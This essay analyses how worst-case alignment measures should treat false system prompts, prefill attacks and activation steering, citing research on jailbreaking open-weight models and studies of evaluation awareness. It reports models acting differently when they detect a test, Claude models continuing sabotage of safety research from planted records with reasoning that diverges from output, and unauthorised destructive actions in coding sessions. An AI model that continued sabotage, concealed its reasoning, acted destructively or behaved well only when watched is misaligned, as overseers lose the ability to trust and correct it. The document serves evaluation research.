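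Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, matched or beat the company's recent models on most alignment measures. Because that claim is limited to most measures, it may not cover how the models did on harmful system prompts.

Another difficulty with these audits is that their system prompts are false. No real business is behind them, and a capable model may notice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic analysed Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice it made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in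 which direction, this changes the model's behaviour.

If a model behaves better because it recognizes that a scenario is a test, the audit underestimates how badly it would behave for a real operator with the same aims. This problem may be worst in the most extreme scenarios. In the Sonnet 5 audit, the model openly speculated about being in a test in about 6% of transcripts, and Anthropic says that these generally involved the most extreme scenarios. An investigator who makes a system prompt more harmful in search of the worst case may also be making it less believable.

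### What an unlimited liar can do

Adding system prompts makes the triviality objection much stronger if the definition judges replies by their outcomes. Suppose the context class includes both towers from the earlier example. The model recommends the south staircase with probability a and the north staircase with probability b. Any other reply leaves the person stranded, so it is unacceptable in both towers. The misbehaviour rate is therefore 1 − a where the manager is honest and 1 − b where the manager is lying. Since a + b can't exceed 1, at least one of these rates is 50% or more.

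This holds for any model or human in the same position, even one with perfect values and unlimited intelligence, because the information needed to tell the towers apart is missing. Used this way, the definition also perversely penalises models for using evidence. A model that always trusts the manager has a worst-case rate of 1, while one that picks a staircase at random gets the best possible score, 0.5.

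When a safe third reply exists, a model can escape the trap by being unhelpful. If a customer asks whether a biscuit contains nuts, the model can tell them to check the packet instead of relying on the shop's system prompt. But a model that did this with every fact would be of little use to the shop, and caution isn't always safe, as the fire example shows.

If the definition instead judges replies by the information the model had, lying to the model raises its worst-case rate much less, because acting on a lie that should have convinced a conscientious agent no longer counts against it. Contexts in which the model should have refused can still raise the rate, particularly if training has made the model defer to operators. These include open instructions to cause harm, orders to deceive users, and claims too weak to justify the risk. But they give no new reason to expect all models to have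 the same worst-case rate, and in Anthropic's audits the models' average scores do differ.

A drawback of this standard is that someone has to decide how trusting a conscientious agent should be. Two evaluators could agree on every fact about a model, including the probability of each reply, and still disagree about whether it passes if one thinks an operator's word is enough to justify giving certain medical advice and the other wants proof.

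## Should words placed in the model's own reply count?

A false system prompt misinforms a model about the world. A prefill can misinform it about its own conduct, because someone else writes the opening of the reply and the model carries on from there. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the technique by one change to the usual sampling of a reply to a request x. The caller fixes the first k tokens, a₁ to aₖ, and sampling starts at the next one:

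next token ~ P(· | x, a₁, …, aₖ).

Only the source of the first k tokens differs, while the weights, the request and the way the model computes each probability stay the same.

### The probability that a prefill throws away

Write a for the whole opening. One way for the model to give an unacceptable reply to x is to write a by itself and then go on badly, so by the chain rule of probability

P(bad | x) ≥ P(a | x) × P(bad | x, a).

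Suppose a is four tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 1%, so it begins one reply in 100 million this way. Suppose also that it misbehaves 95% of the time after this opening. The opening then adds only about one in 100 million to the ordinary misbehaviour rate. A provider handling a million such requests a day would see the failure about three times a year. But if prefills count as contexts, anyone can start the reply with a, and the worst-case rate W is at least 95%.

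The ordinary rate is an average of the rates after every possible opening of length k, weighted by the model's probability of producing each opening. A worst-case definition that includes prefills takes the largest of these rates, no matter how unlikely the model was to produce that opening.

Rearranging the inequality gives a limit on the damage an opening can do:

P(bad | x, a) ≤ P(bad | x) / P(a | x).

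If a model misbehaves in at most one in a million replies to a request, then after an opening it would use in one in a thousand replies, it misbehaves at most once in a thousand. This limit is the overall rate of misbehaviour divided by the probability of the opening. For the one-in-100-million opening, the limit is 100, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. Good behaviour on ordinary prompts therefore guarantees good behaviour only after likely openings. A developer can reduce misbehaviour on ordinary prompts by making bad openings rarer or by making the model stop after them, and tests on ordinary prompts barely distinguish a model that has learned only to avoid bad openings from one that has also learned to stop.

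One compromise is to count only openings above some minimum probability, but a fixed minimum could exclude ordinary long openings, because every long text is improbable. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of one half, the whole passage has a probability below one in a quadrillion, though it may be typical of what the model writes. A workable cut-off would have to compare an opening's probability with that of the model's typical openings of the same length. It would also have to group openings by meaning, since many ways of agreeing to a request may together be much more likely than any one of them.

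### Part of the input or part of the behaviour?

One argument for counting prefills is that the model receives a single sequence of tokens, in which the markers separating the user's turn from the assistant's are also tokens. A definition that covers all token strings therefore already includes strings that stop partway through a reply. The framework of Wolf and colleagues also suggests that prefills will work, because an opening that starts to comply should be evidence for the ill-behaved component.

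Someone who wants to exclude prefills has to explain why text in the model's reply should be treated differently from the rest of its input. The best reason is that the reply is supposed to record what the model did. A user's message sets up a situation and the reply shows how the model handles it, so a tester who writes the start of the reply has supplied some of the behaviour under test. Similarly, if somebody else makes a chess player's first ten moves and leaves them in a bad position, the rest of the game is informative about how well the player defends, but the game is poor evidence of how they open.

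A prefill also gives the model false information, since it presents words the model didn't write as the model's own. Under the standard from the previous section, a model is excused if it acts as a conscientious agent would have acted on the same false information. How far that excuse applies here depends on what the prefill contains. A person who found half of a threatening letter on their desk, in their own handwriting, with no memory of writing it, would have no reason to finish it. A prefill that merely begins to comply with a harmful request likewise gives the model no new reason to comply, so a model that continues has misbehaved.

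Other prefills contain invented evidence. One might state that the assistant has already confirmed with the hospital's pharmacist that a large prescription is genuine. If that were true, it would be right to help, and the model may be unable to tell whether the check took place. The earlier test for false claims applies here too, but a model would ordinarily have better grounds for trusting its own notes than a stranger's assurance. A forged note can therefore excuse more than a forged user message can, though it can't excuse help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

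Prefills are dishonest, which may excuse some failures but doesn't justify excluding all prefills. The chess objection is stronger. Someone who wants to know how a model will behave when nobody tampers with its replies needs the ordinary failure rate, which weights each opening by how likely the model is to write it.

### Scoring only the continuation

If we count prefills, we have to decide which words to judge. Suppose the caller pastes in a complete harmful document as the opening of the reply. If we judge the whole reply, it is unacceptable with probability 1, even if the model adds only an apology. This holds for every model, including one that has only ever produced refusals. The stronger form of the triviality objection would then be true by construction, and we would learn nothing about the models from it, because the caller wrote all the harmful text.

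The remedy is to score only the tokens the model sampled. To do this, Struppek and colleagues used two other language models as judges and showed them the original request and the continuation without the prefill.

This rule can miss harm that comes from combining the prefill with the continuation. If the caller supplies nine steps of a procedure and the model supplies the tenth, the tenth may look harmless on its own. A judge who also sees the prefill can assess how much the continuation adds to what the caller already had, which is more useful. Both approaches avoid the trivial tie. A model that breaks off and gives the same polite refusal after any opening passes at any sensible limit, so passing is still logically possible when prefills count.

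### How open-weight models did

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of prefills so far, on 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 prefills, with five variants in each of 23 styles. None of the styles imitated the habits of a particular model. An attempt counted as a success only if two judges both found that the continuation gave strong practical help with the request.

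Each model's most effective single style succeeded on between 74% of requests (for GLM-4.7) and over 90% (for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS). The figure for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, comes from a setup that also left the model's reasoning section empty. Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant. If a request counts as a success when any of the 23 styles works, the rate was close to 100% for nearly all of these models and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Some reasoning models resisted the generic openings fairly well, but not the ones that Struppek and colleagues had tailored to them.

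For comparison, each model also received every request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help at least once on 83% of the requests, whereas Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next had the highest refusal rates. Prefilling therefore had little effect on DeepSeek-R1 beyond what repeating the request would have achieved, but it largely removed Kimi's advantage. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, and in one series of Qwen3 reasoning models robustness fell as size increased.

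These percentages are shares of requests, while the misbehaviour rate r(M, c) is a share of replies. A style succeeded on a request if any of its five variants did, and the chance that at least one of five attempts works can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Success on 74% of requests therefore requires an average misbehaviour rate of at least 14.8% per prefill, and success on 90% requires at least 18%. So W is at least about 15% for GLM-4.7 and 18% for the four models above 90%, and all five models fail at a limit of 1%.

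The near-perfect scores with all 115 prefills don't establish that the models have the same W. A perfect score requires only one of the 115 prefills to work on each request, an average success rate of 0.9% per prefill. As with Astra and Sol, models with very different misbehaviour rates can therefore score about the same when given many attempts. The scores would still make it unsafe to release any of these models on the assumption that it refuses.

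### Safety training a few tokens deep

The standard explanation for this weakness concerns an earlier generation of models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of their harmful test requests with one of two stock refusal phrases.

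To measure the effect of those phrases, the researchers prefilled refusals in the replies of models that had received no safety training. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a prefill, and to 2.1% when its reply had to begin with a short apology and the words "I cannot". For Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and a model learns this from ordinary writing. A developer can therefore get excellent safety scores by teaching the model to start its replies with a refusal, while leaving the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged.

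Qi and colleagues found signs of this shortcut in real training. They had a jailbroken model write harmful answers to 330 requests, then compared how versions of a model with and without safety training predicted each token of those answers. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the researchers prefilled more of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

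Training left this gap for two reasons. People who write example replies for a model to imitate rarely write one that starts to comply and then refuses. And reinforcement learning rewards or penalises replies that the model samples itself, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, there are almost no bad openings to penalise.

The second point follows from the inequality above. Training responds to how often the failure occurs, which is P(a | x) × P(bad | x, a). When P(a | x) is one in 100 million, P(bad | x, a) can stay at 95% with almost no effect on the reward. Training that targets only the ordinary failure rate therefore creates almost no pressure to fix failures that a prefill exposes.

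### Attempts to train deeper

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained models on the missing examples, which are replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) later tested this training with much longer prefills in *Any-Depth Alignment*. After 500 tokens of harmful text, the ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four sets of requests, while the version with the extra training refused in 47% to 61%. The extra training did not noticeably increase refusals of harmless questions. However, the model still failed to refuse in around 40% or more of cases, and the protection weakened as the prefill grew. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly moves the point of failure further into the reply. They found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted prefills and which they regarded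 as strongly trained in this respect. Its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

Their scoring was somewhat crude. They searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases, so a model that changed the subject without explicitly refusing, or refused a paragraph later, would have counted as failing.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy does not change the model's weights. At regular intervals, the software that runs the model pauses the reply, inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software sends the refusal and stops. Otherwise it deletes them and resumes the reply. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens. In a second version, the software runs a simple classifier on the model's activations at the inserted marker to determine whether to stop.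 On open-weight models, this version caught nearly 100% of harmful replies at every length up to 2,500 tokens.

The results suggest that a model halfway through a harmful reply still carries a clear internal signal that the text is harmful, even though its sampled words don't reflect this. A check that uses this signal doesn't improve the model's own score under a worst-case definition, because the check is part of the surrounding software, like the classifiers that protect Anthropic's products, and leaves r(M, c) for the model alone unchanged. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the check.

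More recently, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) modified a common training method in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one safe and one unsafe. The model sees the pairs in order of difficulty, beginning with requests where its answer before this training already resembles the safe reply. Training is also divided into stages, and each stage's changes are measured against the model from the previous stage. Across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, this lowered the success rate of five attacks by an average of 16.5 percentage points compared with the usual method, without loss of general ability. Only one of the five attacks is prefilling, and the others work through the prompt, so the gain against prefills alone could be larger or smaller. The paper also reports that the effect of safety training extended beyond the first few tokens.

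### Closing the interface while keeping the test

Anthropic stopped letting most of its customers prefill the model's replies, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude 4.6 的新功能*, its Chinese-language guide to that release, directs developers to structured outputs and system-prompt instructions instead.

The limits on editing earlier parts of a conversation have a different purpose. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that they are meant to hinder distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's outputs without permission. Customers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, but a customer could get the model to reveal it by altering the conversation that came before. The limits cover Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They also cover Fable 5.1 and several other models, but only for API accounts created since August 31, 2026. The later discussion of access considers whether removing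 an interface could make the same weights better aligned.

Anthropic still tests its models on words they did not write. Its system cards distinguish a partial-turn prefill, which is a prefill in the sense used so far, from a full-turn prefill, in which the tester inserts complete earlier messages attributed to the model. The published audit score covers full-turn prefills, and the judge assigns it only in sessions where the investigator used one. The chain rule applies to these too, because the model had some probability, often tiny, of writing the inserted message itself.

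In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Claude Fable 5, was about as susceptible to prefilling as the older Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6, though the absolute rate remained low. The two audits used different investigator models, so these results don't establish that Sonnet 5 is more susceptible than Mythos 5. Prefilled scenarios can also look artificial. In one that portrayed a rogue AI, Sonnet 5 wrote in its reasoning that this was "obviously" a test of whether it would continue to comply.

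The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a more realistic experiment on a pre-release version of Mythos 5. The model worked as an agent on AI safety research. In some runs it started afresh, and in others it continued from an invented record in which it had already begun to sabotage the research. It never sabotaged anything when it started afresh. The table shows what happened when the models continued from the invented record.

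| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Reasoning and visible output disagreed, where it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 14% | 69% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0% |

The last column covers only cases where the invented record included reasoning. For the three models that seldom continued, it is presumably based on few transcripts. The Institute treats a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its output as a sign of covert behaviour.

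The Institute was unsure how much these results matter in practice, because a deployed model may never see such a record. But it gave several reasons to take them seriously. A model might start a harmful task in good faith and learn only later what the user intended, or a small misstep might grow into a large one. A misaligned copy of a model might also pass its behaviour to others by writing the text that they continue from. In each case the record of bad conduct would be at least partly genuine, so the objection that prefills are forgeries would be much weaker.

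In another test, Anthropic took real internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without proper authorisation, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and had several models continue it. Models were more likely to be destructive when continuing their own sessions than when continuing another model's. This is a selection effect, because each session was chosen because the model that produced it had acted destructively. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic averaged over sessions from different models. The main objection to counting words placed in a model's reply is that the model would practically never write them, and this objection doesn't apply to an opening the model wrote in real use.

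Prefills clearly strengthen the claim that no model passes, at least for open-weight models. The evidence that all models fail equally is much weaker. Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted generic openings better than its rivals, and Mythos 5 continued sabotage at least seven times as often as the other Claude models. A definition can therefore include prefills and still separate models, provided it scores only the continuation. But a single worst-case rate over prompts and prefills together would record the 14% for Mythos 5 without showing that the model never began the sabotage itself. Prompts and prefills need separate scores because starting sabotage and continuing it are different properties, which a developer would fix in different ways.

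## Should changes to the model's internal activations count?

Prompts, system prompts and prefills all reach a model as tokens, and the model computes its activations from them. Activation steering changes the activations directly, without changing the tokens. A worst-case definition that counts steering as a context therefore includes how the model would behave if someone altered its activations while it was running.

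### A push at every position

The steering direction d is usually the difference between two average activations. Suppose each activation at some layer were a list of three numbers, although real models use hundreds or thousands. If the activations at the last token average (4, 1, 2) over a set of polite messages and (1, 1, 3) over a set of rude ones, d is (3, 0, −1). Steering with strength α = 0.5 then changes a later activation of (2, 5, 2) to (3.5, 5, 1.5). The middle number stays the same because its average was the same in both sets.

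The software usually adds the same αd at every position in both the prompt and the reply. Through attention, the additions at earlier positions affect each new activation before αd is added to it. A negative α steers the model away from the concept.

Interest in steering as a safety problem grew after Arditi and colleagues (2024) published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found one direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether the model refuses. Pushing activations along it could cause or suppress a refusal. Other researchers later bypassed safety training with vectors they had not carefully optimised.

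### States that no prompt produces

One reason to leave steering out of the context class is that it can put a model in a state that no text could. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a precise version of this claim in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They compare steering to a brain implant that moves a muscle by bypassing the person's natural control of it.

They build on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts give different activations with probability 1 when a developer sets the weights to random numbers before training. An activation produced by a prompt therefore identifies that prompt, and one can ask whether any prompt would produce a given steered activation.

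By Theorem 4.2, if someone steers the model with a randomly drawn vector while it reads one prompt, the probability that the resulting activation equals an unsteered activation from another prompt is zero. This holds for any pair of positions in the two prompts.

In practice, however, experimenters compute their vectors from the model's own activations rather than drawing them at random, and such a vector might happen to point from one prompt's activation to another's. Theorem 4.4 rules this out, almost surely, for vectors that are the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts. The theorem requires mild conditions, for example that the prompts in the two sets are not all the same length.

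An adversary could also force a match by subtracting the activation they have from the one they want and using the difference as the vector. By Theorem 4.5, the match almost surely fails at the next position if the adversary keeps using the same vector. If they can choose a new vector at each position, they could repeat the subtraction and copy the activations of another prompt of the same length.

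The proofs all treat the squared distance between the steered and unsteered activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth, and of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Mishra and colleagues therefore only need to find one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero. Random starting weights then have no chance of making the distance zero, and Nikolaou and colleagues had shown that ordinary training preserves this kind of property.

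To test the theory, Mishra and colleagues steered three small open-weight models, with between 0.5 and about 1 billion parameters, in two ways: by suppressing refusal and by adding an "evil" persona. They used ten prompts for each. They then tried to work backwards from the activations to a prompt, using an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that matches, then moves to the next position.

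The algorithm recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it does without steering.

This test is weaker than it may appear. The first token has nothing before it, so its unsteered activation has only as many possible values as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Steering it by any noticeable amount will produce a value that matches none of them. The algorithm also considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so it would not find a longer prompt with a similar effect.

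In a second experiment, the researchers used longer prompts, putting between 1 and 64 examples of the model answering other harmful requests before each harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as the number of examples grew. In the other two models, the distance rose much less, but the examples still didn't bring the activations close to the steered ones.

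The examples and the vector thus had a similar effect on refusals through different changes to the activations. However, the distance includes differences in every direction, and 64 examples affect more than the tendency to refuse. They also change the topics and format the model has just read, for instance. The examples could therefore move the activations a long way overall and still shift them along the refusal direction by about as much as the vector does.

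### Near misses

There are only countably many prompts (they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), while activations in the theory can vary continuously. Exact matches between steered activations and those that prompts produce are therefore bound to be rare. Close matches may still exist, just as a random point on a ruler is almost surely not at an exact fraction of an inch but has fractions arbitrarily close to it. The theorems don't establish how far a steered activation is from the nearest one that a prompt can produce, and Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

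Taken as a test of what counts as a context, the theorem also excludes too much. It applies equally to a random vector a billion times shorter than the ones people use, which would have no noticeable effect on the model's replies. Even ordinary use doesn't meet the exact standard. When a computer processes several prompts in one batch, rounding can give slightly different activations for the same prompt, so Mishra and colleagues had to accept close matches in their own experiment. (The theorems don't cover rounding, but the experiments gave similar results on a version of the Llama model that stores its weights in only four bits each.)

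r(M, c) depends on what the model writes, and different activations can lead to the same words. In one of their smaller experiments, Mishra and colleagues asked a model to copy text it had written under steering, and it did so word for word with different activations. This wasn't a real safety failure, since the text was already in the prompt, but it shows that a prompt can sometimes reproduce a steered model's behaviour even when no prompt can reproduce its activations. To justify excluding steering from a behavioural definition, one would have to show that steering produces behaviour no prompt could, and the theorems don't establish this.

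### Trading examples for steering

On another account, steering and prompting both change a model's belief in a concept, such as a persona it might adopt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats examples in the prompt as evidence for the concept, and a steering vector as a change to how probable the concept was before any evidence.

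Most of their experiments used yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement, with answers that matched a persona such as a narcissist. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength from −10 to 10, and averaged over 100 random sequences of examples for each combination. They then fitted a formula that, in slightly different notation, is

log-odds of the persona's answer = b + kα + gN^q.

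Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, α is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples. The fitted constants k and g set how much steering and examples each matter. The exponent q is below 1, so the hundredth example adds less than the tenth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is −8, k is 2, g is 1 and q is 0.5. With no steering and no examples, the model gives the persona's answer about once in 3,000 questions. Without steering, it takes 64 examples (√N = 8) to bring the log-odds to zero, where the odds are even, and steering reduces the number of examples needed.

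| Steering strength | Persona's answer with no examples | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 64 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 36 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 16 |
| 3 | 12% | 4 |

With the first unit of steering, the attacker needs 28 fewer examples. The second unit reduces the number by another 20, and the third by another 12. Steering in the opposite direction works as a defence, and at a strength of −1 the attacker would need 100 examples.

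The formula fits the data closely. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bigelow and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and observed probabilities at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. They found similar correlations for two other models of about that size and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take to switch the model's behavior, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B.

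It resembles the framework of Wolf and colleagues, in which a prompt multiplies the odds of an ill-behaved component. Steering would change the component's starting odds. But Theorem 1 assumes that each additional bad sentence adds at least a fixed amount of evidence, whereas in these experiments the evidence per example declined. The total keeps growing, so a long enough prompt still succeeds. If harmful prompts follow the same curve, however, the prompt may have to be much longer than Theorem 1 implies.

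The formula holds only for a limited range of steering strengths. Above about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others, steering stopped having a regular effect, and with very large vectors the answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no, however many examples the prompt contained. Another model, Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. The formula also describes averages over many prompts in tasks where the reply is a single label, so more evidence is needed to show that examples and vectors are interchangeable for a long reply to a dangerous request.

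Mishra and colleagues call this account a useful abstraction but object that the two methods lead to different internal states. Both groups can be right, because Bigelow and colleagues measured answers while Mishra and colleagues measured activations. The Bigelow result is more relevant to a definition based on answers. Under such a definition, counting steering as a context raises the worst-case rate W over prompts of unlimited length only where steering can do something that prompts can't. If a moderate vector does only what more examples would do, counting it barely changes W, because those prompts already include the extra examples.

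### Taking away the signs of a test

Developers also use steering to estimate behaviour in ordinary contexts. Suppose a tester wants the misbehaviour rate r(M, c) for a real request c, but only has an imitation that the model can recognise as a test. The tester finds a direction that separates activations on tests from activations in real use, steers the model away from the "test" end, and checks whether it behaves worse. The steered run here is an estimate of how the model would behave in a context that the tester can't reproduce in text, not a further member of the context class.

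The UK AI Security Institute had reason to want such an estimate when it tested Claude Opus 5. In results published by Anthropic in July 2026, the Institute noted that all the models it studied could tell its tests from records of real use when asked to, so it could not be confident that good results would carry over to deployment.

Anthropic had already tried suppressing these signals in Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as finding "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" in its automated audit. The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while results on other evaluations changed little.

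Anthropic suggested two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests indicate. Alternatively, noticing that a request looks like a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then notice the same thing about a real criminal's request, and the steering would have disabled a useful defence. thezvi remarks that finding out which is true shouldn't be very difficult. One way would be to rerun real misuse attempts that the model had refused, with the same vector applied. If the model began to comply with those too, the vector would be removing more than the suspicion of being tested.

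Later findings make the second explanation plausible but don't settle the matter. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. In many of the transcripts Anthropic examined, mostly from the audit, these descriptions showed the model internally classifying a user, an instruction or the whole scenario as an attempt to manipulate it, even when the model didn't say so. Such suspicion would be useful against both testers and criminals, and a vector aimed at test awareness could easily weaken it.

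Steering results can also mislead when the vector has too little effect. According to thezvi, steering made Opus 4.6 less likely to mention that it might be in a test but generally had little effect on its unspoken awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments on a model that produces a detectable marker more often when a situation looks like an evaluation. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that the situation was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero, while steering vectors worked less well. If a model's behaviour stays the same under such a vector, its awareness of tests may not affect its behaviour, or the vector may have failed to remove that awareness.

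Few published figures show how large the effect is. Mishra and colleagues mention a trial in which a Claude 4.5 model misbehaved 8% of the time under one such vector, but they cite the system card of the previous generation for it. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview also increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to tell tests from real use internally, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also often showed signs of test awareness, which it did not always express.

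Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. In its September 2026 analysis of the model behind Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists a pattern it calls "knowingly failing a refusal evaluation", in which the model's activations indicate that it considers its environment fake. In such cases, removing the signs of a test might improve the behaviour. Anthropic found this pattern by reading the activations without changing them. Reading them doesn't affect the model's reply, so it raises no question about contexts.

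### When the vector contains the reply

The triviality objection is much stronger for steering than for text. Mishra and colleagues tested seven small chat models on 572 harmful requests. They ran each model with no attack, with a one-word prefill, and with steering that suppressed refusal. The table shows how often each model's replies contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

| Model | No attack | One-word prefill | Steering |
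|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with extra training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

With no attack, the best and worst models are 56 percentage points apart. Under steering, the gap is 9 points, and it would be 2 points without the last model. The measure is crude, because a steered model that produced nonsense would also count as failing to refuse. If we accept the measure and count this kind of steering as a context, W is at least 91% for all seven models, so they are nearly tied.

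The last model is a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs a model's activations and trains it to behave well anyway. The prefill had no effect on it, but steering succeeded on 91% of requests. Mishra and colleagues argue from this case that failure under steering doesn't show that a model will fail under a text attack. That is reasonable, although testing one prefill gives little evidence about all the other prompts a determined attacker could write.

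All these results came from one fixed vector per model. Someone who can choose a different vector of any size at each position can do far more. The model's last step computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation, so adding a vector to that activation changes every score by a calculable amount. If some direction raises the desired token's score by more than any other's, adding a large enough vector in that direction brings the token's probability arbitrarily close to 1. The person steering can then do the same with a new vector for each remaining token in the reply.

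This argument doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model. It applies even to a network that answers every prompt and prefill with the same polite refusal, which passed when only text counted as a context. If such vectors also count as contexts, W is essentially 1 for every model built in the usual way, and the stronger form of the triviality objection is correct.

In practice, much less control is enough. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) searched for changes to the activations of a text's first few tokens that would make a model produce an exact sequence chosen in advance. Fort made these changes just after the model had converted the tokens into vectors. The target sequences were random tokens, so the model had no tendency to write them. In eight small models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, changing the activations of a single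 token could control between about 24 and 128 tokens of output half the time.

The number of controlled tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the activation vector. In the Pythia family of models, fixing each output token took about 15 to 25 of the numbers in the vector. In the smallest Pythia model, the effect was as strong with 100 tokens between the altered token and the output as with none, and with about 2,000 tokens between them, the change still fixed around 8 output tokens.

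Replacing input tokens was far less effective than changing activations. In the same small model, Fort had to replace about 8 input tokens to control one output token, whereas changing the activations of one token controlled about 24. Changing activations therefore gave roughly 200 times as much control per token. These models are old and tiny by current standards, and the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

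The amount of information an activation vector can hold explains much of this. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, one activation vector consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. A reply of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes roughly 2,000 bits to write down. The vector can therefore hold about 16 times as much information as the reply requires, and the search in effect encodes the reply in a form that the model will decode.

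Scoring only the tokens that the model sampled worked for prefills, but it doesn't work for steering, because a steered model samples every token of its reply even though the person who chose the vector may have determined all of them. The standard from the discussion of false system prompts doesn't help much either. It excuses a model that acts reasonably on false information, but a vector gives the model no information about the world to act on. If a steered model has an excuse, it is the same one as the person with the brain implant, whose arm moved without their deciding anything. How far that excuse applies depends on how much of the reply came from the vector.

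A better rule is to require one vector to work for many different requests, and to choose the vector before choosing the request on which to judge the model. Fort also searched for single changes that would each produce a different output after each of up to eight texts, and found that the length of output a change could control for each text was inversely proportional to the number of texts. If the same relationship held for the 572 requests in the table, a vector that could determine 128 tokens for one request could determine only about a fifth of a token for each, too little to contain the replies. When one vector leads a model to answer hundreds of varied requests, most of the content must therefore come from the model.

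This rule makes a failure under steering informative about the model, but it doesn't restore the differences between models, because the near-tie in the table came from vectors that the rule allows. Separating those models would require a further restriction, such as a cap on the vector's size. As with prefills, it also makes sense to report the steering result separately, as Mishra and colleagues recommend, because a single combined rate would make the last two models in the table look almost the same.

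The line between input and activations is less clear for models that accept images. Fort points out that some of these models turn a picture into vectors and insert them among the vectors for the text, so uploading a picture can produce activations that no word would. Pictures are ordinary inputs, but a definition that counted only the activations text can produce would exclude them.

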